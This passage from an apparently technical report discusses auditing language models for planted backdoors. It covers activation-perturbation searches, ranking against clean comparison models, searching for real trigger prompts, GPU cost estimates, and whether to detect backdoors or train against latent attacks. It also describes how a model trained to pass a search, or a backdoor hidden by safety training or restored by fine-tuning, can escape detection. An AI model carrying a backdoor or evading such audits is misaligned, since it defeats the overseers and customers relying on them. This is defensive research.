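The removal experiments give some support for searching several layers. Random starting points may all miss a backdoor's gate, so the auditor could add others taken from differences between activations on ordinary prompts, which lie in directions that real text produces. Whether this helps is unknown. Given Anthropic's experience, a tenth of the typical activation length is a reasonable first value for the budget. The auditor should also try smaller and larger values and record the smallest that succeeds.

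Ranking perturbations by how well they transfer to new prompts worked for CLIBE on text classifiers. But the refusal direction in clean chat models also transfers well, so the ranking has to compare the suspect model with clean ones. A perturbation that works on 60 of 100 new prompts in the suspect model and on at most five in any clean model is more suspicious than one that works on 95 in the suspect and clean models alike.

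To look for a real input, the auditor can check which prompts push the activations the same way as the perturbation. With f(x) for the activations of an ordinary prompt x at its last token, and δ for the perturbation at that position, the score of another prompt x′ is

(f(x′) − f(x)) · δ / ‖δ‖.

The auditor runs a large and varied collection of prompts through the lower layers, ranks them by this score and has the model answer the highest-ranked ones. This needs no gradients. Activation-matched finetuning succeeded with prompts related to a trigger, which gives some hope that this search would work, but Hughes and colleagues' trigger searches failed. The method will probably miss a trigger that is a meaningless string, and some perturbations match no prompt.

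The final decision depends on people or models reading strange text, which is where many of the AuditBench investigations went wrong. These readers should see outputs from the suspect and clean models mixed together, without labels. To escalate, auditors could run other detectors, such as Microsoft's scanner, search the training data for examples of the behavior, or withhold the tools the model would need to do harm.

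### Cost

Published runs give a rough idea of the price for small models. The latent adversarial training runs by Sheshadri and colleagues in 2024 took less than 12 hours on one GPU for models below 10 billion parameters. That time covers updating the weights as well as the attacks, so 12 hours is probably a generous allowance for one behavior on one model, although a detector may need more restarts. An audit of ten behaviors on the suspect, 19 clean models and 20 backdoored ones would then take

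10 × 40 × 12 = 4,800 GPU-hours,

or about three days on 64 GPUs. BEEAR's removal procedure took about six minutes per model, and at that speed the same 400 searches would take 40 hours on its developers' hardware. Neither figure includes making the 39 comparison models or reading the results.

If the compute required grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the larger estimate becomes 600,000 GPU-hours for a trillion-parameter model, 125 times as many as for an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer would probably test fewer behaviors and use fewer comparison models, which would weaken the statistical evidence.

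The method's effectiveness at that scale is less certain than its price. Anthropic's experiments show that a developer can alter a frontier model's activations across many conversations, but they used a few fixed vectors. No one has published measurements of how many restarts an optimizer would need, which layers would be best, or how large a perturbation a clean frontier model can withstand. Agents would be harder to audit because a backdoor might act only after hours of work, and the auditor would have to keep perturbing the model throughout or guess the right moment.

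### What each outcome would justify

If a real input reliably produces the behavior in the audited model but not in matched clean models, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. Anyone with a copy of the model can check this evidence, and it justifies withholding the model regardless of who was responsible. It doesn't identify who planted the behavior or prove that anyone did.

If auditors can produce the behavior by perturbing the model's activations but can't find an input that triggers it, they have only a lead. That justifies further investigation and perhaps temporary limits on what the model may do, but it doesn't justify accusing the supplier of planting a backdoor.

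If the search finds nothing, the auditor can report only which behaviors, prompts, layers and budgets it covered, and how many known backdoors it caught under the same settings. Writing "no backdoor found" without those details may lead readers to assume far more. Suppose one model in 100 from a source has a backdoor, and the search catches 60% of those models and flags 5% of clean ones. A model that passes has about a 0.4% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1%. If the supplier has trained the model to pass this search, the chance stays at about 1%.

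### Detect it, or train against it regardless?

A developer could skip detection and train every model against latent attacks before release, as BEEAR recommends. The developer then wouldn't need to choose a threshold, find clean models for comparison, or worry about false alarms. Published results are also much better for removing backdoors than for detecting them.

The 2024 experiments removed backdoors only partially, and safety training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Che and colleagues found that unlearning, which targets knowledge rather than backdoors, can also be reversed. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't make the suppression more durable, since tampering brought accuracy back to 64% with it and 57% without it. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning undid every unlearning method that left the model usable. A customer who fine-tunes a treated model could therefore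 restore a backdoor without knowing it was ever there.

Training also destroys evidence of the backdoor. If poisoned documents caused it, they are still in the training data and can affect the next model. The developer would look for them, or warn other companies that used the same data, only after detecting the backdoor. A model trained against a particular search will tend to pass it, whether or not the backdoor is gone.

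A developer can do both: save an untouched copy of the model to search, and train the release version against latent attacks whatever the search finds. It should then test the release version with a method that wasn't used in the training. For a customer with downloaded weights, little time and a small budget, training is probably the better first step, provided the customer doesn't assume the trained model is free of backdoors. A developer that builds one model on another has more reason to run the search, because a backdoor it never identifies can return in the next release.
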